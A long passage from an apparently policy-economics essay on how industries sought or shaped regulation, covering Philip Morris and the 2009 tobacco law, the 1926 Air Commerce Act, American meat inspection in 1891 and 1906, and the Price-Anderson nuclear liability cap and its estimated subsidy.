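In 2001 Philip Morris preferred two Republican bills, from Representative Tom Davis and Senator Bill Frist, but tried to hide this. Parrish told the *Washington Post* that the company had "significant problems" with the Davis bill, but its public relations firm appears to have drafted Davis's talking points, a letter seeking co-sponsors and a newspaper article.

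The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the leading anti-tobacco lobby, opposed the Davis bill, as did the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association. They objected mainly to a clause that prevented the FDA from making cigarettes unpalatable. They argued that if the FDA ordered a change and smoking fell slightly, manufacturers could cite the fall as proof that the change was illegal.

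Democrats took control of the Senate that June, and Scruggs advised negotiating with Senator Edward Kennedy, who could win over the health groups and block hostile amendments. Months of negotiation produced a bill in 2004 that both Philip Morris and the health groups supported (Redhead and Burrows, 2007, *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*). The bill passed the Senate but not the House. When a Philip Morris executive then described the health groups as partners, the groups wrote to demand that the company stop.

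McDaniel and Malone suspected that Philip Morris had endorsed the 2004 bill because it knew the bill would fail. That explanation is less likely given that the company kept supporting the legislation until 2009, when Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency and the bill was almost certain to pass. By then, the terms were fairly different from those the company had first asked for.

| | What Philip Morris wanted in 2000–01 | The 2009 law |
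|---|---|---|
| Banning cigarettes | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Changing cigarettes | Only if adults would still enjoy them | Allowed if it protects public health, but nicotine cannot go to zero |
| Warnings | Text only, on 25 percent of the packet | Large graphic warnings, front and back |
| "Light" and "ultra light" | Keep the terms | Prohibited |
| Reduced-risk products | Judged by the benefit to individual smokers | Judged by the effect on the whole population |
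| State powers | Keep the 1965 limits on states | States may restrict advertising but not set product standards |

The health groups defended the deal by arguing that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year yet was exempt from ordinary consumer protection law. According to *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009), they believed they could win FDA regulation only by compromising with the industry. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Trusting Regulatory Science* (2026) quotes the American Cancer Society's view that only the FDA had both a public health mission and the necessary scientific expertise.

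Glantz and colleagues thought the health groups had settled for too little, and pointed to two earlier compromises. The 1965 law put warnings on packets, but it stopped states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising and gave manufacturers a defence in court. In 1970 health advocates helped take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. Broadcasters then no longer had to carry free anti-smoking messages in reply, which had been affecting viewers more than the advertisements had. By contrast, health groups had won smoke-free flights despite the industry's full opposition. Glantz and colleagues also noted that the groups had negotiated the main terms when Republicans seemed likely to govern for years, and did not reopen them after the 2008 election.

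Other critics in public health objected to particular provisions. In a report that Landman quotes, Joel Nitzkin of the American Association of Public Health Physicians called the bill "a big gift to Philip Morris" because it protected existing cigarettes and made it harder to introduce less harmful products. A Black health group withdrew its support over menthol, according to a headline in SourceWatch's *FDA tobacco bill watch*. The leading health groups still backed the bill to the end. Their alliance with Philip Morris resembles Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, except that the two sides negotiated the bill's text with each other.

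### Who gained from each provision

The law revived most of the FDA's 1996 rule. It ended tobacco brands' sponsorship of sports and entertainment and limited advertisements in magazines with many young readers to black text on white. Reynolds and Lorillard, which together had about 38 percent of the market, said they accepted FDA regulation in principle. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) suggests that the two companies feared smokers would choose brands they already knew. Philip Morris's Marlboro alone outsold all of Reynolds's and Lorillard's brands combined in 2008, according to a Washington Examiner column, *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’*. Philip Morris gained relative to these rivals, but it had wanted to keep marketing freely to adults. Its parent company, Altria, raised free-speech objections under the First Amendment even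 in its letter endorsing the bill.

Premarket review did more to protect existing companies. Under U.S. Congress' *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009), any product that was not on the American market on 15 February 2007 counts as new, and so does any later modification. The date is the day on which lawmakers reintroduced the bill that year. A manufacturer can bring in a new product in two main ways:

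- It can show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one on sale on the cut-off date, meaning that it has the same characteristics or raises no different questions of public health.
- It can apply for full review and show that the product is appropriate for the protection of public health, counting both the smokers who might quit and the non-smokers who might start.

The Congressional Research Service found it hard to imagine an ordinary cigarette passing the second test. Older brands were exempt from both tests. Congress also let manufacturers introduce products for another 21 months, until March 2011, and keep selling them unless the FDA found that they were not equivalent. These rules helped all the established companies, including Reynolds and Lorillard, and disadvantaged future companies and, as Nitzkin complained, anyone with a safer product that differed from the old ones.

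User fees pay for the FDA's work on tobacco. A company's fee depends on its share of sales, so it works like a per-unit cost and gives a large firm no advantage. The FDA's *Tobacco User Fee Assessment Formulation by Product Class* sets the total for fiscal 2026 at $712 million, including about $598 million for cigarettes. A company with half of cigarette sales would pay roughly $300 million, and one with 1 percent roughly $6 million. Testing, reporting and applications, however, impose fixed costs. The economists Macedoni and Weinberger argue that Philip Morris could absorb these far more easily than the makers of discount brands. Congress eased one of these costs by giving small manufacturers at least four extra years to meet rules on manufacturing practices.

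The ban on flavours covered strawberry, chocolate, clove and others but left out menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of the $70 billion cigarette market. More than three-quarters of Black smokers smoked menthol cigarettes, compared with about a quarter of white smokers, and seven former health secretaries urged Congress to include menthol in the ban. The Congressional Research Service reports a widespread view that negotiators left menthol out to secure Philip Morris's support. Yet the leading menthol brand, Newport, belonged to Lorillard, which opposed the law and gained at least as much from the exemption as Philip Morris did. Indonesia, the main source of clove cigarettes, bore much of the cost of the ban and later won a ruling at the World Trade Organization that the United States had discriminated against it.

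Congress left the FDA the power to ban menthol later by regulation. The agency did not propose a ban until May 2022, and its *Tobacco Product Standards* lists the ban as a proposal.

The law bars the FDA from banning cigarettes, which is what Berlind had most wanted for Philip Morris in 1998. The FDA also may not require a prescription for tobacco. Every manufacturer benefited, and the health groups gave up little they could have won, as even Glantz and colleagues accepted. The FDA can still reduce nicotine to a very low level. In January 2025 it proposed a limit that would make cigarettes minimally addictive or nonaddictive, close to the outcome Philip Morris had tried to rule out with its clause on palatability.

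### The "Marlboro Monopoly Act"

Opponents called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The Washington Examiner's *The Marlboro Monopoly Act of 2009* (2009) argued that regulation raises overheads, which burden small businesses most, and that limits on advertising kill new brands. Reynolds and Lorillard made much the same argument, according to The Washington Times (2009).

They were right about the barrier but wrong about Philip Morris's share, which fell from 50.4 percent at the end of 2008 to the mid-forties by 2024. Discount brands already on the market could still compete on price. The industry did become more concentrated, but mainly because Reynolds bought Lorillard in 2015. The law may still have helped Philip Morris, which might have lost more share without it.

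New cigarettes have reached the market slowly. The FDA issued its first decisions on substantial equivalence in June 2013, four years after the law passed. It allowed two Newport cigarettes from Lorillard and refused four other products. In 2019, two cigarettes with very little nicotine from 22nd Century, a small company, passed the full review.

The serious threat to Marlboro came from e-cigarettes, which were a tiny business in 2009. The FDA did not bring them under the law until 2016, and they were then in a worse legal position than cigarettes. A new product could avoid full review if it resembled one on sale in February 2007, but almost no e-cigarettes had been on sale then, so full review was their only realistic route. In the meantime Juul, a start-up, had built the country's leading vaping brand. Altria paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of Juul in 2018 and gave up the stake in 2023,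 when it was almost worthless.

Later that year Altria bought NJOY, a much smaller vaping company, for about $2.75 billion. NJOY had FDA authorisation, which few competitors had. By July 2025 the agency had authorised only 39 e-cigarette products, though manufacturers had applied for millions.

Many sellers ignored the requirement. Altria estimated at the end of 2024 that illicit products, mostly flavoured disposables, made up more than 60 percent of the American vaping market. Reynolds, whose authorised brand Vuse competes with these products, asked a federal trade agency in 2023 to block imports of disposables, while NJOY sued 34 manufacturers, distributors and shops. Reynolds and Altria have also backed state laws that allow shops to sell only vapes on an official list, generally those the FDA has authorised or is still reviewing. Several of these laws took effect in 2025. In July 2026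 the Progressive Policy Institute argued that the FDA's decisions should inform state and local tobacco policy.

Reynolds fought the 2009 law but now relies on the law's main barrier to entry, which sometimes blocks its own products too. The FDA refused to authorise its menthol vapes, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed retailers to challenge such refusals, which helped Reynolds bring its case before a sympathetic court. Two months earlier, the Supreme Court had sided with the FDA against small makers of flavoured liquids. The authorised companies also object to how user fees are charged. The FDA charges no fees on vapes, legal or illegal, as Tobacco Reporter's *Final Guidance on Tobacco User Fees* explains, so fees on cigarettes and other older products fund the whole system.

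Premarket review proved valuable to Philip Morris as a barrier to vapes, but none of this shows that the company planned that in 2001. It could hardly have foreseen vapes, and nobody had them in mind when the company negotiated the bill.

### Did the health groups get what they bargained for?

Smoking kept falling after the compromise became law, from about one American adult in five in 2009 to about one in ten by 2024. Landman had predicted that a law preserving the status quo would leave smoking to decline "at a painstakingly slow rate", since it had taken some 50 years to fall by half. It then fell by about half again in 15 years.

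It is much harder to show that the law caused the decline. The federal cigarette tax had more than doubled, to $1.01 a packet, about two months before Congress passed the law. Many smokers later switched to vapes, which were developed independently of the law. The FDA has also made little use of the powers that the health groups fought hardest for. It took 13 years to propose a ban on menthol and more than 15 to propose a limit on nicotine, and lawsuits by tobacco companies kept the graphic warnings off packets for well over a decade. The FDA's record on young people is mixed. Few teenagers now smoke, but in 2019 more than a quarter of high-school students were vaping.

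Smoking continued to fall after the health groups worked with Philip Morris, contrary to their critics' most serious warning. There is less evidence that the bargain saved many lives. Much of its value still depends on whether the FDA finishes the nicotine rule, which Philip Morris's original terms would probably have prevented.

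## Aircraft makers and meat packers ask for government inspection

An American who paid for a plane ride in 1922, or a German merchant who imported American pork in 1880, had no good way to tell whether the product was safe, whereas smokers who bought Marlboros in 2009 knew that cigarettes were dangerous. In both aviation and meat packing, established companies wanted federal inspection so that customers would trust what they sold. Aviation companies got a law in 1926 close to what they had asked for, though one of their main allies had wanted a stricter one. The large meat packers fought in 1906 over who would pay for inspection, what their labels would show and whether they could challenge inspectors in court.

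### Flying before 1926

Before 1926, no federal law required pilots to have a licence or aircraft to pass an inspection. After the First World War the army sold its surplus planes, including a wartime trainer called the Jenny, which cost about $300, roughly the price of a Model T Ford. Many went to barnstormers, travelling pilots who performed stunts and sold one- or two-minute rides for 50 cents or a dollar. *Flying in the 1920s* (Clark, 2012) reports that pilots kept their planes tied down in fields and repaired them with whatever the local hardware store had.

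The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, the industry's trade association, counted the accidents of 1922. TIME reported that about 1,200 civilian planes were flying, half of them for established companies with repair shops, regular inspections and experienced pilots. Those companies had 12 accidents, which injured seven people. Barnstormers, also called "gypsy" pilots, had 122, which injured 100. The difference is about tenfold, though the chamber represented the established companies and its figures don't adjust for how many hours each group flew.

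Passengers could not see that difference when they looked at a plane. If they judged every operator by the average, they would have expected

(12 + 122) accidents ÷ 1,200 planes ≈ 11 accidents per 100 planes

although the established companies had only 2 per 100. Suppose those companies had halved their accidents, from 12 to 6. The average would have fallen only from 11.2 to 10.7, so a company that spent heavily on safety would have won few extra customers. One operator's crash, meanwhile, made people more afraid of flying with anyone.

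Advertising could not solve this, because a reckless pilot could make the same claims as a careful one. The economist George Akerlof described the problem in a 1970 article on used cars. He argued that owners of good cars won't sell because buyers will pay only for average quality. A government inspector has no planes to sell, so the public has more reason to believe him, and he can ground the planes that fail. Nuclear operators began inspecting one another's plants after the Three Mile Island accident for a similar reason. AI companies have argued that regulation would help people trust their products.

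### Private certificates

Private organisations tried to supply this assurance first. The Aero Club of America, a society of wealthy enthusiasts, began licensing aeroplane pilots in 1909, and 3,544 people held its certificates by 1919. But Watner explains in *Chaos in the Air?* that the club could punish a dangerous pilot only by excluding him from competitions and record attempts. Most barnstormers had no interest in either.

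Insurers had a stronger reason to find out which pilots and aircraft were safe. In 1920 five insurers formed a pool that sent questionnaires to every known pilot and graded more than 200. It also arranged for Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, to certify aircraft and investigate crashes. By mid-1923 the laboratory had issued only ten certificates of airworthiness. The pool suffered heavy losses and disbanded in 1926. Insurers also had little idea how courts would assign liability for a crash.

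Watner opposes government regulation on principle and thinks private rules would have developed in time. The insurers' grading of pilots suggests that private bodies could judge safety, but they had much less success getting people to submit to evaluation. A pilot who expected to fail had no reason to apply, and few passengers in a farmer's field would have known to ask for a certificate.

Investors were wary too. Edward Shaughnessy, the Post Office official who took over the government's air mail service in 1921, tried to hand it to private carriers. According to van der Linden's *Airlines and Air Mail* (2002), nobody would risk the capital without a subsidy. Safety was therefore only part of the industry's difficulty in raising money.

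### How Congress came to act

Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, considers this not quite accurate. Manufacturers distrusted one another, and aviation's lobbyists often couldn't agree on what to ask for. Several bills failed. Hoover publicised the industry's problems and sponsored a useful expert report on them, but he mishandled the drafting of an important bill and alienated some influential congressmen.

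Two events in 1925 ended the stalemate. The Kelly Act allowed the Post Office to pay private companies to carry air mail, which drew large investors into aviation. Then a navy airship crashed, and General Billy Mitchell, who wanted an independent air force, accused the government of criminal neglect. His allies in Congress wanted a single department for military and civil aviation. President Calvin Coolidge thought such plans unnecessary and expensive, so he asked an old college friend, the banker Dwight Morrow, to lead an inquiry. The Morrow Board heard 99 witnesses, rejected the single department and recommended a bureau of air navigation under Hoover.

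Senator Hiram Bingham, a member of the board, introduced a short bill that the Senate passed in December. William MacCracken, a lawyer who had helped found the National Aeronautic Association, wrote much of a stricter House version, which would have covered airports and flights within a single state and made violations a crime. The final law left airports to local governments and required federal licences only for interstate and foreign commerce, though its traffic rules applied to everyone on the airways. It imposed a civil penalty of $500 for most violations.

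The FAA, the agency that now regulates American aviation, says that Coolidge signed the law at the urging of industry leaders. But those leaders had been asking for years, and Nick Komons, whose *Bonfires to Beacons* is the standard history, gives much of the credit to Coolidge's political skill. The industry's support was probably sincere, since its trade association was already asking for a federal law in its report for 1922, when Congress was not threatening anything worse. The companies may also have wanted one national rule because states and cities had begun to write their own.

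### How certification worked

U.S. Congress' *Air Commerce Act of 1926* (1926) required the Secretary of Commerce to rate the airworthiness of aircraft, examine pilots and mechanics, write traffic rules and publish the causes of accidents. The government would also light the airways and provide weather forecasts for pilots. The Act set no fee for any of this, so taxpayers bore most of the cost.

The Act gave the industry more than inspection. Landowners had been able to argue that planes crossing their property were trespassing, but it created a public right to fly above a minimum safe altitude. It also barred foreign aircraft from carrying passengers or goods between places in the United States.

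The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Air Commerce Regulations* (1927) created the "approved type certificate", which covered every copy of a design:

1. The manufacturer submitted drawings, a description of the materials and a stress analysis signed by the responsible engineer, all under oath.
2. The department checked the design against minimum strengths. The wings of a plane weighing up to 2,500 pounds, for example, had to withstand 6.5 times their normal load when they met the air at a steep angle.
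3. An inspector compared a finished plane with the drawings, and the plane then had to pass flight tests.
4. After that, the manufacturer swore every three months that it was building no plane that differed from the approved design.

A plane also needed enough power and wing area for its weight. If W is the weight in pounds, P the horsepower and S the wing area in square feet, the rule was

(W ÷ P) × (W ÷ S) ≤ 200

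(W ÷ P) + (W ÷ S) ≤ 30

A 2,000-pound plane with 100 horsepower and 250 square feet of wing would pass. It carries 20 pounds per horsepower and 8 pounds per square foot of wing, which gives a product of 160 and a sum of 28. A plane that failed the formula could still qualify by taking off within 1,000 feet, climbing 250 feet in the first minute and stopping within 1,000 feet of touching down.

Type certificates were optional, but manufacturers building in quantity had good reason to apply for one. The stress analysis was a fixed cost that they could spread over many planes, whereas someone who built a single commercial plane after July 1927 had to submit the same information for that plane alone. Private pleasure planes did not need a licence.

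Manufacturers also had little to fear from officials. If the department refused an application, the applicant could demand a public hearing within 20 days, and the refusal was invalid if the department missed its deadlines. The department promised to keep designs confidential and could accept reports from a manufacturer's own employees. MacCracken, who became the first head of the department's Aeronautics Branch, told manufacturers that "mainly we'll rely on you to comply voluntarily".

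### What happened after 1926

American companies built about 1,200 aircraft in 1926 and about 6,200 in 1929. The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America's *Aircraft Year Book 1929* (1929) reports that airlines carried more than four times as many passengers in 1928 as in 1927. Engine makers had depended on the military but now had more commercial than military orders. Insurers formed a new pool to cover aircraft. The chamber praised the Aeronautics Branch for guiding the industry without holding it back.

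It is hard to say how much of this growth came from certification. The chamber traced the public's new confidence to 1927, the first year of the regulations but also the year Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic. Congress had also authorised five-year programmes of military orders. Van der Linden argues that air mail contracts largely created the airlines by giving them a market and a source of capital. The mail contracts explain the investors' behaviour better than certification does, since investors started companies to bid for them before the Act passed.

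The effect on accidents is even less certain. Before 1926 no federal agency had to record civil crashes, so there is no reliable rate to compare with later ones. Total deaths rose in the late 1920s as more people flew. Airline travel became much safer per mile in the 1930s, but aircraft, radio and weather forecasting were also improving then.

Regulation hurt barnstormers most. Within a few years inspectors were condemning the old wartime planes most barnstormers flew, and traffic rules prohibited commercial stunt flying. The Gates Flying Circus disbanded in 1929. By its own records it had carried at least 750,000 passengers without seriously injuring any, so the rules removed more than just the dangerous operators.

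Manufacturers had a commercial reason to welcome this, because a $300 surplus Jenny competed with every new plane they built. Raising rivals' costs is therefore a plausible second motive, though a weakening one by 1925, since Downs notes that the surplus was running out. Certification did not close the industry to newcomers, who were still entering in 1928 while other manufacturers merged. The Depression later ruined far more manufacturers than the stress analysis did.

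### Meat for export

Large meat packers had faced the same distrust abroad forty years earlier. Between 1879 and 1883, Italy, France, Germany and several other European countries banned American pork, citing trichinosis, a disease people catch by eating undercooked pork containing parasitic worms. American exporters suspected that these governments mainly wanted to protect their own farmers. The bans applied to every packer, however clean its plant, and a packer's own guarantee could not lift them.

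Congress authorised inspection of pork for export in August 1890. In March 1891 it extended inspection to live animals whose meat would go abroad or cross state lines. The government paid for the inspections, and the largest packers benefited most because they shipped the most. Germany lifted its ban on American pork that September, partly because of inspection and partly because the United States had agreed to keep admitting German sugar duty-free.

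The packers also faced opposition at home. Refrigerated railway cars allowed them to slaughter cattle in Chicago and undercut butchers across the country, who said in response that Chicago beef came from diseased animals. Minnesota required cattle to be inspected in the state within 24 hours before slaughter, which would have excluded all Chicago beef. The Supreme Court struck down that law in 1890.

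Libecap's *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (1991) links the 1891 law to the Sherman Act, the previous year's antitrust law. He argues that both partly reflected the fears of local slaughterhouses and of farmers who sold cattle to the packers. Mises Wiki's *Meat packing*, a libertarian account, quotes his finding that there was "no evidence of a major health issue" over beef at the time. On this view, the packers' rivals could demand federal inspection to restrain the packers, and the packers could use it to answer a damaging rumour. This view also implies that distrust can reduce an industry's sales even when its product is fairly safe.

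### The fight of 1906

In 1906 the novelist Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, which described filthy conditions in Chicago's packing plants. Investigators sent by President Theodore Roosevelt confirmed much of his account, and the packers lost sales at home and in Europe. Congress passed a new inspection law in June. Mises Wire calls it a myth that the law was an attack on the big packers. The packers did tell Congress they favoured stronger inspection, but strongly opposed the version Senator Albert Beveridge had taken through the Senate.

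| | Beveridge's version | What the packers wanted | The 1906 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Packers, by a fee on each animal | The government | The government, $3 million a year |
| Date on canned meat | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Disputes with inspectors | The Secretary of Agriculture decides | Packers can appeal to the courts | No special right of appeal |

Beveridge's fee would have been a per-unit cost, but the government paid instead, so the packers got the official stamp for free. With a date on the cans, shoppers would have known how old each one was and would probably have left the oldest on the shelf. The stamp showed only that the meat had passed inspection, which helped to sell all of it equally.

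The right of appeal mattered because an inspector could condemn a carcass or withdraw inspection from a whole plant, which could then no longer ship meat to other states. Roosevelt gave way on the fee and the dates but refused to let the courts review inspectors' decisions. By then the packers were trying to limit a law they could not stop, so their support in 1906 was partly a fallback, whereas in 1891 it had been more genuine.

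The law required clean plants as well as healthy animals, and small packers found it harder than large ones to pay for rebuilding. But Congress exempted farmers and retail butchers, and packers who sold only within one state stayed outside federal inspection until 1967.

### What companies resist in an inspector

An official stamp is worth more to a company when the inspector is more independent, but independence also makes inspectors more expensive and inconvenient. After the aircraft makers' arrangement of 1926, for example, American regulators continued to rely on manufacturers' employees, and by the 2010s Boeing staff were doing much of the work of certifying Boeing's planes for the government. Two crashes of the new 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. China and the European Union grounded the plane before the FAA did, although foreign regulators had usually followed the FAA's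 judgement on American aircraft. In 2020, Congress tightened the supervision of manufacturers' employees who do certification work.

Companies may also want the inspection stamp to be the same for everyone. In December 2003 inspectors found one cow with mad cow disease in Washington State, and Japan, South Korea and dozens of other countries stopped buying American beef from any packer. Creekstone Farms, a small packer in Kansas, wanted to test every animal it slaughtered to win back its Japanese customers. The Department of Agriculture refused permission. The main cattle producers' association also objected, fearing that shoppers would think untested beef was unsafe and that every packer would then have to pay for tests. Creekstone sued, and a federal appeals court sided with the department in 2008.

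## Nuclear power and the cap on accident liability

The companies that built the first American nuclear power plants asked Congress for a liability cap, a legal limit on the damages they could be made to pay after an accident. They did not need to ask for inspection, because a 1954 law already required a federal licence for every reactor. Congress granted the cap in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and promised up to $500 million of public money for victims. The companies gave up very little in exchange for the cap in 1957, although the same Act opened reactor licensing to more public scrutiny. Congress later made them pay without proof of fault and share the cost of one another's accidents.

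### Why the companies wanted protection

Before 1954 the federal government owned every American reactor and carried the risk. A law passed that year let private companies own reactors but made them responsible for any damage. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic business, told Congress that the liability problem was "bigger than any that business has ever had to face". Reactors were a small part of what General Electric sold, but one accident could cost more than the company was worth.

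Insurers formed three pools, which together offered about $60 million of liability cover for each plant. No American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million before. The insurers would not offer more than $60 million because reactors had almost no accident record from which to calculate a premium.

In March 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, sent Congress a study of how bad a nuclear accident could be. *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740, modeled an accident at a reactor much smaller than a modern one, about 30 miles from a large city. In the worst case, half the radioactive fission products escaped into the air. Depending mostly on the weather, the accident would kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000 and cause between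 $500,000 and $7 billion in property damage.

The few experts willing to guess put the yearly chance of a major release at between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for each reactor. The study warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact", but it used the most pessimistic one to work out the danger from 100 reactors:

100 reactors × 1/100,000 a year × 3,000 deaths = 3 deaths a year

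That gave each American about one chance in 50 million of dying in a reactor accident in any year, compared with one in 5,000 of dying in a car accident. The low average reassured the public but did little to help a company that a single accident could ruin. The worst case would have cost more than 100 times the available insurance.

It is less clear that the companies would have refused to build. In 1955 the president of Consolidated Edison said that a lack of insurance would not delay his company's planned reactor north of New York City. A year later he said the company would build the reactor but not fuel it. In March 1957 McCune told Congress that General Electric would stop work on the Dresden plant near Chicago unless the bill passed, and that its contracts allowed this. But after an earlier version of the bill died in July 1956, industry representatives had privately assured the AEC's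 chairman, Lewis Strauss, that the delay would not hold up their projects.

These statements are compatible because a reactor endangers the public only once it runs, and the first large private ones were still years from completion. The companies could keep building while they pressed for protection. Their reluctance to operate without it was probably real, and utilities elsewhere shared it. A Canadian utility executive said in 1994 that his company would not have built its reactor without Canada's cap, according to Heyes and Liston-Heyes's *Capping Environmental Liability*. Vaccine makers have made a similar case to Congress.

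The government could also have built the plants itself. A bill to have the AEC do so passed the Senate in 1956, but the Eisenhower administration opposed it and the House sent it back to committee. Democrats then declined to bring up the liability bill, which delayed it until 1957.

### What Congress passed

At a private meeting with Congress's atomic energy committee in 1956, utilities and manufacturers asked the government to cover all damage beyond what private insurance would pay. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed and argued that any upper limit would be arbitrary. Senator Clinton Anderson, who had once run an insurance agency, thought Congress would never approve an unlimited commitment. His committee's staff director suggested a limit of $500 million because it was halfway between zero and $1 billion.

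Under the 1957 law, payment after an accident at a large reactor worked as follows:

1. The owner's private insurers paid the first $60 million.
2. The government paid up to $500 million more, in return for a yearly fee based on the reactor's size. For the largest reactors of later decades the fee was about $90,000.
3. At $560 million, liability ended for everyone involved, including the reactor's designers, builders and suppliers.
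4. If the damage was greater, victims would divide the $560 million among themselves, unless Congress voted to give them more.

The capped fund was less than the companies had asked for, but this hardly affected them because they would have paid nothing beyond their insurance under either plan. The limit protected the Treasury at the expense of victims. After the worst accident considered in WASH-740, the fund would have paid about eight cents for each dollar of damage.

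### Did the companies accept regulation in return?

Anderson added three safety provisions to the bill. An expert committee on reactor safety, which had existed only at the AEC's discretion, became permanent and had to review every application for a power reactor. The AEC had to publish the committee's reports and hold a public hearing on each application. Anderson wanted these changes because in 1956 the AEC had approved an experimental reactor near Detroit despite the committee's doubts and had withheld the committee's report from the public.

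General Electric and the electrical manufacturers' association endorsed these provisions, which suggests that the companies did not see them as a concession made to get the cap. The insurers also endorsed them, having said in 1955 that they could not cover reactors without strict safety standards. The objection came from the AEC, which feared delays but gave way because it wanted the liability bill. The bargain was therefore mostly between Anderson and the AEC.

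The provisions also required little of the companies, since they governed how the AEC reached its decisions and did not demand any particular safety equipment. Representative Chet Holifield, the bill's main opponent, proposed an amendment to bar the AEC from licensing a reactor if the expert committee objected, but the House rejected it. General Electric may have supported public hearings to reassure the public, which was also why aircraft makers supported certificates.

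In 1966, reactor owners accepted a more substantial obligation in return for the cap. Congress required them to give up most of their legal defences after a serious release of radiation, so victims could seek compensation without having to prove that anyone had been careless.

### From public money to shared premiums

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with "retrospective premiums". If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance will pay, every owner of a large reactor must contribute an equal amount for each reactor, up to a limit. The limit was originally $5 million. By 1982 there were 80 reactors in the scheme, enough to cover the whole amount above private insurance:

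$160 million of insurance + (80 × $5 million) = $560 million

The government no longer had to promise anything for large reactors. But the liability cap was still $560 million, although consumer prices had more than tripled since 1957.

Opponents of two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas challenged the cap in court. To have standing to sue, they had to show that the plants would probably not be finished without the cap, so they relied on the industry's own warnings to Congress. A federal judge ruled in their favour in 1977, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 1978. It held that Congress could reasonably limit liability to encourage nuclear power, and that a guaranteed fund, the waiver of defences and Congress's promise to act after a disaster were a fair substitute for the right to sue for full damages.

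Congress raised the limit per reactor to $63 million in 1988. In March 2024, it used a spending law to extend the scheme to the end of 2065.

| | Private insurance per site | Maximum from each reactor | Government | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | Nothing | $500 million | $560 million |
| 1982 | $160 million | $5 million | Nothing | $560 million |
| 1988 | $160 million | $63 million | Nothing | About $7 billion |
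| 2025 | $500 million | $158 million, plus a 5 percent surcharge | Nothing | $16.3 billion |

The figures for 2025 come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), which counts 95 reactors in the scheme. The $158 million limit rises with inflation every five years and last rose in 2023, so it still applies in 2026. An owner pays no more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so victims of a very large accident could wait more than six years for the full amount.

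No American accident has cost more than private insurance covers. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to payments of about $71 million. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American liability cap for a similar accident, with three reactors releasing radiation, would be $47.8 billion.

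Congress has given builders of small reactors easier terms. A plant made up of several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts counts as one reactor, so the owner of six 120-megawatt reactors would owe at most $166 million after an accident at another plant, instead of almost $1 billion. Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts owe no retrospective premiums. Their liability is still capped at $560 million, and the government pays any part of that amount their insurance does not cover.

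### How large is the subsidy?

The cap saves reactor owners the cost of insuring against damages above the cap. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) defines this subsidy as the premium for full insurance minus the premium for the insurance the law requires. Since nobody sells full insurance, economists have to estimate what it would cost.

In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated how likely an accident of each size was by fitting a curve to the premium for the first $160 million of cover and the official estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They then used the curve to price the damage above the cap.

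Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, a comment published under the same title, found that the original calculation misread the insurance contracts. It assumed that insurers paid only for accidents costing less than $160 million. In fact they pay the first $160 million of any accident, so that

premium = expected cost of accidents below $160 million + ($160 million × chance of a larger one)

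On the mistaken reading, small accidents alone had to account for the whole premium. That made the curve too high and overstated the probability of large accidents. Correcting the mistake reduced the estimates considerably.

| Subsidy per reactor per year | Before the 1988 increase in the cap | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million | $22 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $13.3 million | $2.3 million |

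Even the lower estimates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. In the corrected version, the chance of an accident costing at least $10 billion is 8 in 10 million a year. Multiplying the two gives an expected cost of only $8,000 a year. Most of the estimated subsidy must therefore come from parts of the curve where there are no data.

Anthony Heyes conceded much of this in the magazine Regulation (2002). The method assumes that insurers know the true odds of an accident and set their premiums accordingly, but he thought they were as ignorant as everyone else. He called his own estimate unreliable and no closer to the truth than the one it corrected. He guessed that the subsidy was between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. A large reactor produces roughly 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so both estimates for the period after 1988 come to less than 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, which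 is below his range.

Using data from two government studies, the Congressional Budget Office concluded that the subsidy was probably worth less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The figure is low partly because the cap had risen to about $10 billion by 2008, so only extremely large accidents would exceed it.

The estimates also assume that an owner without a cap would insure itself fully. Geoffrey Rothwell, co-author of the highest estimate, later questioned this assumption. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, quotes his conclusion that there had been "no direct subsidy". Companies in other dangerous industries buy what insurance they can and go bankrupt if the damage is greater, so victims might collect less without the Act than with it. This is a good argument that the Act helps victims, but not that it costs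 the public nothing. Without the Act, owners would at least have their own assets at risk, and nuclear companies' long campaign to keep the cap suggests that they value it.

### Does the cap weaken care?

Holifield warned in 1956 that the bill would let private companies take undue risks with public safety. Economists call this moral hazard. Heyes and Liston-Heyes distinguish two ways it could arise. An owner has too little reason to prevent an accident, because other people bear part of the cost. Once the damage has passed the cap, the owner also can't reduce its liability by stopping the accident from getting worse.

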